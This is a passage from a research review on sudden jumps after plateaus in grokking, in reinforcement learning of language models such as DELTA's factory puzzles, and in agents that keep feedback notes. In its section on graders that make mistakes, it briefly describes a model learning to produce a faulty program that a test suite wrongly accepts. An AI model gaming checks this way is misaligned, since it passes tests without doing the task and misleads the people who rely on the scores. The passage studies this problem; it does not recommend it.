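where the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. At a transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross near the same point. They crossed at a training share of around 0.39. A second set of runs, with six moduli up to 397 and more closely spaced shares, put the crossing at about 0.42 and reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.057 to 0.019.

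The fluctuations also kept growing with size. A formula for unlimited growth fitted their peaks better than one that levels off, by 16.8 points on AIC, a standard score for comparing models. This is substantial evidence against that form of smooth change, but Bi and colleagues tested no others. They also couldn't tell whether the transition is continuous or, like boiling, involves two distinct states. At the two largest moduli, U became negative, which hints at two states, but the individual runs formed a single cluster.

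This boundary is in the amount of data, not in the training time of a single network.

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) linked a network's weights in an artificial graph, let large gradients spill over to neighbouring weights, and measured how far the resulting cascades spread before and after the jump. The size of the largest cascade grew as N^D, where N is the number of weights. Across eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, with six seeds each, D rose from 0.90 before the jump to 1.20 after it. In a network ten times as large, the largest cascade would therefore be about 8 times as large before the jump and 16 times as large after it.

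The networks trained on all four possible examples of the task, XOR, which left no new ones to test generalisation. The experiment therefore showed a sudden improvement but not delayed generalisation. A companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), repeats the analysis on addition modulo 59, where generalisation does lag behind training accuracy, and Wang reports that D crosses 1 there too. Since D changed gradually, it seems more useful as a progress measure than as proof of an abrupt transition.

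### Rank falls after the jump

The effective rank of a weight matrix is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. A matrix that uses k directions equally and ignores the rest has an effective rank of k. Researchers had often seen effective rank fall when networks grok, and some had proposed that pressure towards simpler, low-rank solutions causes the jump.

Mehendale and Chopra tested when the effective rank of the MLP's input weights falls in 30 transformers, 29 of which grokked. All 29 had memorised the training set by step 250. Their effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after accuracy on new examples reached 95%, whether that happened early or late in training. The fall usually began before accuracy reached 95%, but in 28 of the 29 runs accuracy had already passed 10% when it began. From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks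 that grokked and by only 15–23% in networks that never generalised.

They then forced matrices to have low rank from the start by replacing a matrix with the product of two narrower ones. This replacement also changes how training proceeds. Even without a limit on rank, it delayed grokking in the transformer from about step 10,500 to step 14,100, so the fair comparison for the low-rank runs is with an unrestricted product. Limiting the MLP's input weights to 32 directions left the average at 14,350 steps, and stricter limits made grokking less reliable. Limits on the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

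Each limit had only five runs, and their timings varied by thousands of steps, so a small speed-up could have gone unnoticed. The results still make it unlikely that falling rank drives grokking in these networks. They don't refute the circuit-efficiency account, which concerns the size of the weights rather than their rank.

The fall in rank may instead reflect the removal of memorised answers. Before the transition, each weight matrix needed 27–53 directions to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values, compared with 8–13 afterwards. Most of this drop happened while excluded loss was rising.

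### Does grokking matter outside the laboratory?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is an edge case with little relevance to practical training. It appears mainly on small artificial data sets and weakens as the data set grows. Attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings had failed, and experiments that produced it on other kinds of data had used unusually large starting weights.

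In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, which shows that it doesn't require mathematical tables. But they had to create the conditions for it, and they could also eliminate it on the tables, so their results don't show that ordinary training produces such delays.

The leading explanations partly support the sceptics. In Varma and colleagues' account, grokking requires one solution that is learned quickly but is inefficient, and another that is learned slowly but is much more efficient. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a range of efficiencies and learning speeds, which would make the transition less sharp. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because the losses on old and new examples then fall together. Language models are usually trained on most of their text about once,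 which is much closer to that case than to thousands of passes over a small table.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) provide the most direct evidence from a larger model. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, they examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They reported local grokking, in which the loss on some groups of training text levelled off well before the model improved on similar benchmark questions. The delay was longer for text that the model learned later. They did not find that the model first memorised most of its data and later began to generalise everywhere.

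This evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to get them right consistently, so each group's accuracy had to rise at about that point. As they acknowledge, low loss on text the model has read only once may also reflect general knowledge rather than memorisation.

Another finding doesn't depend on that grouping. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the routes for different texts became more alike after the loss on those texts had levelled off. The model was evidently still reorganising how it processed text it could already predict, though this doesn't establish that the reorganisation caused the later gains.

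Jeffares and van der Schaar still consider grokking useful for testing general theories of learning. Their examples include work by Prieto and colleagues (2025), who found a numerical instability in softmax while studying grokking and developed a more stable version.

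## Reinforcement learning experiments: near-zero reward, then rapid success

Sun and colleagues call the jump in their puzzle experiment grokking, but it differs from the delay in supervised training, where a model masters its training problems early and generalises late. Their model failed almost all of its training problems for hundreds of steps, and it learned very little from those failures because it learned only from reward. The experiment is part of DELTA, a collection of programming problems the team built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model a method it couldn't use before.

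The main puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. One kind of machine removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot down a path that depends on that colour. Another adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so the model can't have seen solutions during pretraining. In a family of puzzles called HAS, the factory should accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A checker runs each factory the model proposes on a set of test tapes.

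Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Researchers write this as pass@128 = 0, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

### Partial credit first, then full success

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 HAS puzzles with GRPO and kept 100 others for evaluation. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, training stalled because every attempt failed. When they rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct.

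The two rewards worked much better in sequence. The researchers first warmed the model up on partial credit, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The pass rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

Training with partial credit probably levels off because a bad program can earn a lot of credit. HAS tasks require a yes-or-no decision, so a program that rejects every input passes every test in which rejection is right. A program that passes 90% of the tests earns nearly as much as a perfect one, even if making it perfect would take a completely different design. The all-or-nothing reward gives these flawed programs nothing, but it can only help once the model occasionally writes a correct program.

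The runs used 16 H100 processors and took about three days per 1,000 steps, so the 450-step plateau lasted roughly 32 hours. The main score barely improved in that time, so someone watching the run would have had good reason to stop it.

### How many successes a plateau contains

Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 puzzles, or 768 attempts. The table shows how much feedback these attempts provide at different success rates.

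| Success rate | Average wait for one success | Steps with no success at all | Successes in 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 130 steps | 99% | 3 or 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 steps | 93% | 35 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 steps | 46% | 346 |
| 1 in 100 | Several successes per step | 0.04% | 3,456 |

If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the model therefore produces a correct program about once every 13 steps, compared with seven or eight per step at a 1% success rate. The two rates would look alike on the plotted curve, though the higher one provides a hundred times as much useful feedback.

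Such a plateau could arise without any sudden discovery if the success rate p follows the earlier growth law, under which 1/p falls at a steady rate while successes are rare. Suppose p starts at 0.01% and reaches 1% after 450 steps. Doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% would take about 227 of those steps. Rising tenfold from 0.1% to 1% would take only about 41, and the next tenfold rise would take even fewer.

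Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. Rare successes that compound slowly could produce much the same curve, so the published learning curves can't show whether that happened instead. To find out, researchers would have to save copies of the model during the plateau and sample tens of thousands of programs from each.

The starting score of zero also needs careful interpretation. If the researchers tested all 100 held-out puzzles with 128 attempts each, the score came from 12,800 attempts. By the rule of three, the true average success rate could still have been as high as about one in 4,300.

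*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 64 attempts. In fresh evaluations, the same untrained model solved an average of 2.2% of them within eight attempts, so the problems were very hard for it, but some were not impossible.

The starting success rate matters a great deal when rewards are sparse. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time began to improve rapidly after a 40-step plateau. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. The models also differed in size and design, so the results don't establish a fixed threshold. At DELTA's batch size, even a rate of 0.5% would give almost four successes per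 step.

Clay and colleagues also found that a sufficiently informative reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows at first. For the quotation, they gave more partial credit when the model's text needed fewer edits to match the target. Each corrected character brings the text closer to the target, so the model is less likely to settle on a nearly right answer than it is with a HAS program.

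### What shortened the wait

Sun and colleagues tried to make lift-off come earlier by saving successful programs and reusing them (experience replay). When a puzzle came up again, they added its most recent successes, up to three, to the new attempts. With 742 puzzles and 48 per step, each puzzle came up about every 15 or 16 steps. With replay, a single lucky success can contribute to many updates instead of one.

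Replay made lift-off happen earlier, but the rise that followed was slower than in the ordinary run. A likely reason is that the saved programs came from earlier versions of the model. Examples of what the model used to do well become less useful once it can produce its own successes.

Adding test feedback to replay also made lift-off happen earlier. When the model finished a program, the system replaced the end-of-answer marker with the failed test cases, and the model continued writing. The feedback made training less stable, and the model often repeated its original wrong solution even after seeing which tests it had failed.

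A suitable sequence of easier puzzles could replace the warm-up. The researchers trained the model on basic families, then on one of two intermediate families, and then on HAS. In REGEX, the factory recognises repeating colour patterns. In COMPR, it treats blue as 1 and red as 0 and accepts tapes that represent a large enough number. The two families were about equally difficult for existing language models.

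Training on REGEX led to near-complete success on HAS, while training on COMPR led to a low success rate. Both REGEX and HAS involve finding patterns, so the model could probably reuse part of what it had learned. A family's difficulty alone did not reliably predict whether training on it would help.

The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where partial credit rose a little and then levelled off while the rate of full success stayed at zero. A flat curve in reinforcement learning is therefore not always followed by a jump, at least within the training times the researchers tried.

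Later work has supplied the missing successes in other ways. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* gave the model part of a teacher's solution as guidance and let it finish. The model solved 34% of the 147 problems within eight attempts when given a quarter of the guidance, and 85% when given all of it. The amount of guidance can then shrink during training until the model has to start from the problem alone. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) similarly reports that solution prefixes raised the average reward on hard competition mathematics from 0.091 to 0.790.

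*ExpRL* (2026) resembles DELTA's warm-up more closely. Before training on final answers begins, a language model judge that can see a reference solution gives partial credit for mathematical reasoning. This first stage already improved pass@k on new problems. The judge's scores for unfinished solutions were noisy but broadly tracked which ones were likely to succeed.

### How often the jump recurs

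Sun and colleagues also found a similar plateau and jump with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on HAS, and with Qwen3-4B on REGEX. Qwen3-4B's performance collapsed when training continued long after it had learned the task. Although the model could occasionally succeed on REGEX from the start, a 100-step warm-up still made its progress faster and steadier.

Another jump occurred in BouncingSim, a more familiar kind of programming task in which the model writes a program that calculates where bouncing objects will be at a given time. Sun and colleagues trained on 6,000 problems with an all-or-nothing reward. They skipped the warm-up because the model could already solve a few problems. The success rate on training problems stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to around 70%.

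These repeats make it unlikely that the pattern is specific to HAS. They give little information about how much the timing varies from run to run, because the published configuration lists only one random seed. No outside group appears to have repeated the HAS experiment, although later studies have found related plateaus in other tasks.

Long training doesn't reliably produce a jump. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* trained its model for 1,200 GRPO steps. Average pass@8 on the 147 hard problems rose to about 24% within the first 300 to 400 steps and then levelled off. At the end, the model still failed every evaluation attempt on more than three quarters of the problems. *POPE* (2026) likewise describes training as stalling on problems whose pass@k is near zero, even with larger batches or longer runs.

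A model may have more trouble learning hard problems from a large mixed collection than it did in DELTA. During the 450-step plateau, each HAS puzzle came up about 29 times and received roughly 470 attempts in total. In a collection a hundred times as large, each puzzle would come up less than once on average in the same amount of training. Successes on related puzzles could still help, but the collection might contain few related puzzles.

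### Passing progress from easy problems to hard ones

Training on easy and hard problems together can remove the need for a warm-up. Huang and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for their small transformer, which learns to apply a list of operations to a starting state. They mixed lists of several lengths, with each length R times the previous one, such as 5, 15 and 45 for R = 3.

They proved that the gaps between lengths determine the shape of the learning curve. If R is very large, the model masters one length and then makes almost no visible progress on the next for a long time. Once the success rate on the next length reaches 1%, it climbs to 99% comparatively quickly. If R is moderate, the next length starts to improve much sooner.

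For d possible states, the theorem reduces the bound on the wait by a factor of about

d^(C²/(C + R)),

where C is a constant that reflects how sharply the model distinguishes the right result of a single operation. With d = 100 and C = 4, the factor is 10,000 for R = 4 and 100 for R = 12. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because the theorem describes the limit of very large d and omits constant and logarithmic factors.

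The reason lies in how well attention picks out the next operation. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. The success rate on a list of length L is then approximately Δ^L, apart from lucky guesses. The gradient that improves attention is proportional to

Δ^L(1 − Δ).

While Δ is well below 1, long lists contribute almost nothing. At Δ = 0.8, the success rate is about 33% for 5 operations, 3.5% for 15 and 0.004% for 45. As Δ approaches 1, the factor 1 − Δ shrinks, so lengths the model has mastered also contribute little.

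At any point in training, Δ is lower for longer lists, because attention has more operations to choose from. If the next list is only slightly longer, it starts to provide useful feedback before the shorter one stops. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. If the next list is much longer, the shorter one provides only a faint gradient by the time attention is sharp enough to learn from the longer one. Attention keeps improving during the resulting plateau, but too slowly to noticeably raise the reward on the longer list.

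The proof depends on strong assumptions. The operations form a mathematical group in which applying them in the wrong order almost never gives the right answer by chance. Attention starts evenly spread, and training follows exact average gradients instead of noisy estimates. Most importantly, harder problems differ from easier ones only in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems may also require rarer skills or appear in different contexts.

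Their simulations agreed with the main prediction, though they used a simpler group than the theorem requires. With lists of length 5, 15 and 45, progress passed fairly smoothly from one length to the next. With lengths of 5 and 35, success on the longer lists stayed near zero throughout the run, so this experiment showed a plateau but not the jump that should eventually follow.

### Multiplication with and without the middle steps

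Huang and colleagues then trained two language models to multiply numbers of equal length, rewarding only exact answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three- or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. A 4-billion-parameter model learned four-, five- and six-digit multiplication in separate runs, and some of that skill transferred to numbers with up to nine digits.

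They next trained the smaller model on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits. Accuracy on each longer length began to rise quickly soon after accuracy on the previous length had improved substantially, and even nine-digit multiplication reached a nontrivial accuracy. In a mixture of only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on six digits began to rise quickly only after a long plateau, and accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero. The 4-billion-parameter model behaved similarly on mixtures of 4, 6 and 10 digits and of 4, 10 and 18 digits.

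The smaller model gives the better comparison because both of its mixtures went up to nine digits. Nine-digit problems made up a third of the mixture with gaps but only a seventh of the mixture without them, so the failure can't have come from too little practice on nine-digit problems. For the larger model, the mixture with wider gaps also contained much harder problems, so the gaps may not explain the whole difference.

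These results help explain why the REGEX curriculum worked in DELTA, but they don't explain why COMPR failed. In multiplication, a shorter problem uses most of the same procedure as a longer one, whereas COMPR was close to HAS in difficulty but apparently required a different procedure.

Partial credit may make an elaborate curriculum unnecessary. In the simple mathematical model of *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026), a dense reward guides the learner even far from the goal, and learning converges exponentially fast. Neither generally holds for sparse rewards. Where partial credit can lead to a dead end, as it did on HAS, a curriculum or a change of reward may still be useful.

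### Graders that make mistakes

A grader may reject a correct program or accept a wrong one because its tests miss an error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what such mistakes do to GRPO. They defined

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the grader rewards, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. In their simplified mathematical model, the success rate s follows

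ds/dt = J s²(1 − s)²/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the time unit absorbs the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive. Accuracy therefore rises if correct answers are more likely to earn a reward than wrong ones and falls if they are less likely. If the two are equally likely to earn one, training has no consistent direction.

The researchers tested this on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a model that initially solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. They trained it for 1,410 steps and randomly flipped some of the grader's decisions. Each result in the table is an average over five runs.

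| Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of change matched the theory. A slightly misleading grader nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, while a very unreliable but still informative one improved it. Rad and colleagues caution that the length limit may have contributed to the collapse at J = −0.1. As the model got worse, it may have produced more answers over the limit, which the software gave no reward.

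The theory also predicts that every grader with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy, though at different speeds. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the runs ended at quite different accuracies and may not have finished improving.

Graders with the same J can produce different plateaus. If a grader never rewards wrong answers, σ shrinks as successes become rare, and s grows at a rate proportional to s^1.5. If it sometimes rewards wrong answers, σ stays well above zero and the growth rate is proportional to s², which makes a slow start much slower. This fits the two runs at J = 0.3. By the formula, a problem with a 12.8% success rate would initially improve about 2.3 times as fast when the grader rejected correct answers as when it accepted wrong ones.

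False positives are especially troublesome when correct answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is correct and the grader rewards every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. About 100 wrong answers then earn a reward for every correct one, even though J is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. At DELTA's batch size, training would reward seven or eight wrong answers per step and one correct answer every 13 steps, on average.

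Random mistakes are also relatively mild. A real test suite may accept the same faulty program every time, and a model can learn to produce that program. An average J above zero wouldn't prevent this, since the faulty program would receive the same reward as a correct one.

### New methods or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new methods or mainly makes them use existing methods more reliably, which is often called sharpening. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues argued for sharpening by comparing trained models with their base models. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them when both had many attempts.

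For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model will probably solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Several results from 2026 support the sharpening view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gave a base model and a trained model 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, and the base model solved 20 while the trained model solved 19. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which treats the question as still open, cites a finding that an opening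 cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain in Qwen3 without training.

This evidence comes mostly from problems that the base models could already solve sometimes. The school problems had an average success rate of 23.5% before training, so they reveal little about learning from near zero. The 30-problem comparison is small, and it led its developers to cancel a planned longer run. They didn't test the methods that other researchers claim produce larger gains from prolonged training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, and interprets this as a modest improvement in reasoning.

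### New procedures built from familiar steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) created a task in which they could check every step. A small transformer first learned rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters and the reverse. It then had to reduce a long string to one letter, and was rewarded only for the right final answer. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time would exceed the length limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

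A valid shortcut combines several rules into one step. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" directly. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

The model first got better at applying single rules. Shortcuts that combined steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single steps by about iteration 12,500. Success on the hardest problems improved gradually over training, so learning a new procedure doesn't have to produce a jump.

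Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but soon levelled off. The model learned to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid shortcuts that happened not to spoil the answer. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are more common in failures.

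The result depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. Models whose pretraining data often contained several reductions in a row later developed shortcuts, while models trained on just as many reductions, but less often in a row, mostly did not. Reinforcement learning seems to have built longer procedures from pieces learned in pretraining.

A test with Qwen3-4B gave similar results on logical circuits. The researchers first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, then rewarded correct final simplifications. They tested it on 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. After training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts per problem. Before training, it rarely solved such problems even in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used one kind of shortcut in seven of nine cases, though no demonstration had shown it and no training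 problem had required it.

This is good evidence that training can do more than select complete solutions that the base model already produces at a useful rate. But what the model learned was only partly new, because the base model could already do the individual steps. The length limit made the problems hard, and with a higher limit the base model might have reached some of the same answers without any shortcut.

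Evidence from methods that use a teacher is harder to interpret, because the teacher may have supplied any new ideas. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) alternated reinforcement learning with a few worked solutions to problems near the limit of what the model could solve. The models clearly gained abilities. Their average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

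### What the jump in DELTA says about the dispute

DELTA's before-and-after comparison is strong evidence against a narrow version of sharpening. The base model failed in 128 attempts per puzzle, and the trained model solved nearly all the puzzles. The language and puzzles were new, so the base model probably did not already have a complete HAS method that it could use at any practical rate.

The abruptness of the jump is much weaker evidence of discovery. Because training reinforces successes, a method that starts out producing one success in 10,000 attempts can spread slowly and then appear suddenly. The jump would then look like discovery, although training had only made an extremely rare method more common. The warm-up also changed the model before the plateau began, so some of the important learning may have happened under partial credit.

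Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so a strict sceptic can say that any program was already available to it. This fits Rad and colleagues' equation, in which a success rate of exactly zero can never grow. But if finding a program would take a billion attempts, it doesn't help that the program is available in theory. It is more useful to compare how many attempts a model needs before and after training.

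The choice of task may also explain apparent contradictions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of them to differences in how well the base model already fits the task. Models have seen a lot of school mathematics, so training on it may mainly make their answers more consistent, whereas they had seen no programs in DELTA's invented language.

Testing a model on different problems reveals more about what it has learned than the shape of its learning curve does. After the BouncingSim jump, the model solved 50–75% of somewhat harder simulations but only a few per cent of the hardest ones tested. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined separately trained skills, compared with almost none before training. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with special starting conditions that produce perfectly periodic motion. The model had learned procedures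 that it could extend and combine, but it showed little sign of finding qualitatively different solutions.

Researchers could learn more about the HAS jump by comparing the rare successful programs from the plateau with those written afterwards. If both used the same design, the jump would mostly reflect more frequent use of a method the model had already found. If the later programs used a design absent from a very large sample of earlier ones, the case that the model discovered it late would be much stronger.

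## Observations of language-model agents that store feedback as notes

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file system or a web browser. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, describes a simple feedback loop with notes, in which the agent's weights stay fixed:

1. The agent attempts a task, such as writing a film review.
2. A second language model grades the result against criteria that the agent can't see, and writes a critique.
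3. The agent turns the critique into a general rule and saves it in a text file, or edits a file it already has.
4. Before the next task, the agent lists its files, picks the relevant ones by name and reads them.
5. The text of those files becomes part of its input for the new attempt.

In one case, a critique that the second paragraph lacked a certain style of description became a general rule to mix the senses, with "colors that sound, sounds that taste". Other systems save working programs or records of whole attempts. In the general setting of *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the step that writes the memory may or may not use the grade.

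A sudden improvement is easy to explain in these systems because a single note can change the next attempt, but a long plateau before it is harder to explain.

### If a task needs twenty lessons

Suppose a task requires 20 separate lessons, and in each round the agent has a 10% chance of learning each lesson it still lacks. After n rounds it knows any particular lesson with probability 1 − 0.9^n, and all 20 with probability (1 − 0.9^n)^20.

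| Rounds | Average number of lessons known | Chance of knowing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 13.0 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 17.6 | 7% |
| 30 | 19.2 | 42% |
| 40 | 19.7 | 74% |
| 50 | 19.9 | 90% |

If the agent succeeds only when it knows all 20 lessons, the average success rate of many such agents stays below 1% for 15 rounds and then takes another 35 rounds to reach 90%. Tasks made of many steps show the same slow start and gradual climb. With 200 lessons, the plateau lasts about 21 rounds longer, but the climb takes about as long.

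Each agent's curve has a plateau and a jump, which the average curve does not show. The agent fails in every round until it writes down its last missing lesson, and from then on it always succeeds. About 80% of agents make this switch between rounds 21 and 50.

If each lesson helps by itself, the plateau disappears. This happens in Novikov's model of experience, where each lesson covers a different kind of situation. The average score then equals the share of lessons known, which is 10% after one round, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

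Losing notes matters much more when the agent needs all of them. Novikov proves that if the learner never forgets and the mix of situations stays the same, the learning curve can't fall. But agents that edit their files can delete or overwrite a good rule. If the agent in the example also has a 1% chance of losing each lesson it knows in each round, it will know each one about 91% of the time in the long run. An agent that earns credit for each lesson separately would still get about 91% of the credit, while one that needs all 20 would have them together only 15% of the time.

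### A large improvement after one critique

The largest improvement in Gallego's experiments was from 0 to 9.2 out of 10 after one round of feedback. The task seems to have been writing film reviews, which were graded by deliberately strange criteria that rewarded distorted images, invented words and broken grammar, and counted conventional prose as a failure. After scoring 0 on a review, the model saved a note telling itself to stop writing traditional reviews.

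Only one failed attempt came before the improvement, so there was no plateau. The model could presumably write strange prose all along and only lacked the information that the grader rewarded it. The critique made this almost explicit. One of the files saved in these experiments even lists the weights of the grading criteria, such as 30% for imagery.

Average scores also rose early. Gallego tested three models on short sequences of related tasks. After two rounds of feedback, they did at least as well as versions that critiqued and rewrote every answer. In a longer run that mixed 12 tasks of different kinds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.78 out of 1 on the final tasks with notes and feedback, and 0.52 without them.

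### A program that solves every puzzle

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on the Game of 24 rose from 10% with a plain prompt to 99% when it could keep notes. In each of the 100 puzzles, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a Python program to try every combination, then saved the program in its notes and reused it on later puzzles. A computer can do this easily because there are at most 7,680 ways to order the numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets.

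The researchers also ran GPT-4o with the same detailed instructions, including how to write and run code, but with an empty memory. It solved 19%. Most of the improvement therefore came from saving and reusing earlier work. The researchers didn't tell the model which answers were correct, but on this task it could check whether an expression equals 24.

The 10% and 99% are averages from separate runs, so they aren't two points on one learning curve. At 99%, GPT-4o got only one of the 100 puzzles wrong, so it can't have failed for long before it found the program. A trick that was harder to find could produce a real plateau. If the model had a 2% chance of discovering it on each puzzle, half of all runs would still not have found it after 34 puzzles.

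Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12% to 14% on the same puzzles, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. It did reuse a program on a task that requires filling in missing operators, as in 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6, and there both models went from around 50% or a little less to at least 98%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini generally gained less from notes, because it produced too few correct solutions and its memory filled with flawed ones. A model trained by reward has a similar problem when it almost never succeeds.

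### Fewer failed checks before the first acceptance

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example of steady progress hidden by an all-or-nothing score. In its test, a language model plays an investor who has a trading strategy in mind and reveals its details only when asked. The agent has to find out what the investor wants, collect market data from the web, test the strategy on past prices and deliver the results. The evaluator accepts the work only if the investor is satisfied and none of 15 critical checks fails. One check is for data from after a cutoff date, which would let the strategy profit from knowing the future.

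Four coding agents without memory made 120 attempts in total, and the evaluator accepted none. The researchers then gave one of them, Claude Code, a memory that carried over between sessions, and had it practise each of ten tasks until the evaluator accepted an attempt. After every session, a review step read the graded report and edited the memory. Claude Code passed none of the tasks on the first attempt but eventually passed all ten, taking between 12 and 132 sessions per task, with a median of 34.5.

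On the median task, failed checks fell from 6.3 per session in the first five sessions to 2.6 in the last five before acceptance, while the acceptance rate stayed at zero. The decline was clearest in the two longest runs, where failures fell from 9.4 to 1.6 and from 9.0 to 1.4. In the three shortest runs, the agent failed at least as many checks in the last five sessions before acceptance as in the first five.

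Luck could explain some of these passes. The agent had ten acceptances in 506 sessions, or 2%, and if its chance of acceptance had stayed at that rate, it would also have needed a median of about 35 sessions per task. Claude Code without memory had only 30 sessions, and at a 2% rate it would fail all 30 more than half the time. The fall in failed checks makes it unlikely that the agent's chances stayed the same. But the experiment had no equally long run without memory for comparison. Practice also stopped at the first acceptance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could pass reliably.

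*Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts on a set of web tasks, but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once when given eight attempts. *Hippo* therefore proposes that a self-improving agent should have to outperform plain retries that receive the same feedback.

The check that delayed acceptance most requires a single executable definition for every rule in the strategy. The agent failed it in 77% of the sessions before acceptance. In 42 sessions the agent failed exactly one check, and in 28 of these it was this one. The agent saw its score on the check but not the reasons for it, which could have revealed the hidden strategy. In the twenty-lesson model every lesson is equally hard, but in practice one difficult lesson may account for most of the wait.

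Progress on partial measures doesn't always lead to success. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) followed two models that made trading decisions over 52 weeks and kept a memory of past risks. The share of decisions that triggered the safety controls fell from 100% in the first quarter to 76.9% in the last (probably 10 weeks out of 13). The models' estimates of their own reliability also improved, but neither model became profitable.

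### Agents that improved from the first rounds

Several other agents gained most at the beginning. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), models retried the same problem with all their earlier attempts and the feedback on them still in context. In a 50-round extension of the experiment with three models, accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose by an average of 16.7 percentage points in the first 20 rounds and 2.2 in the next 30. On a second mathematics test, the gains were 21.2 and 3.5 points. These averages cover many problems, so they would look smooth even if the models solved each problem suddenly.

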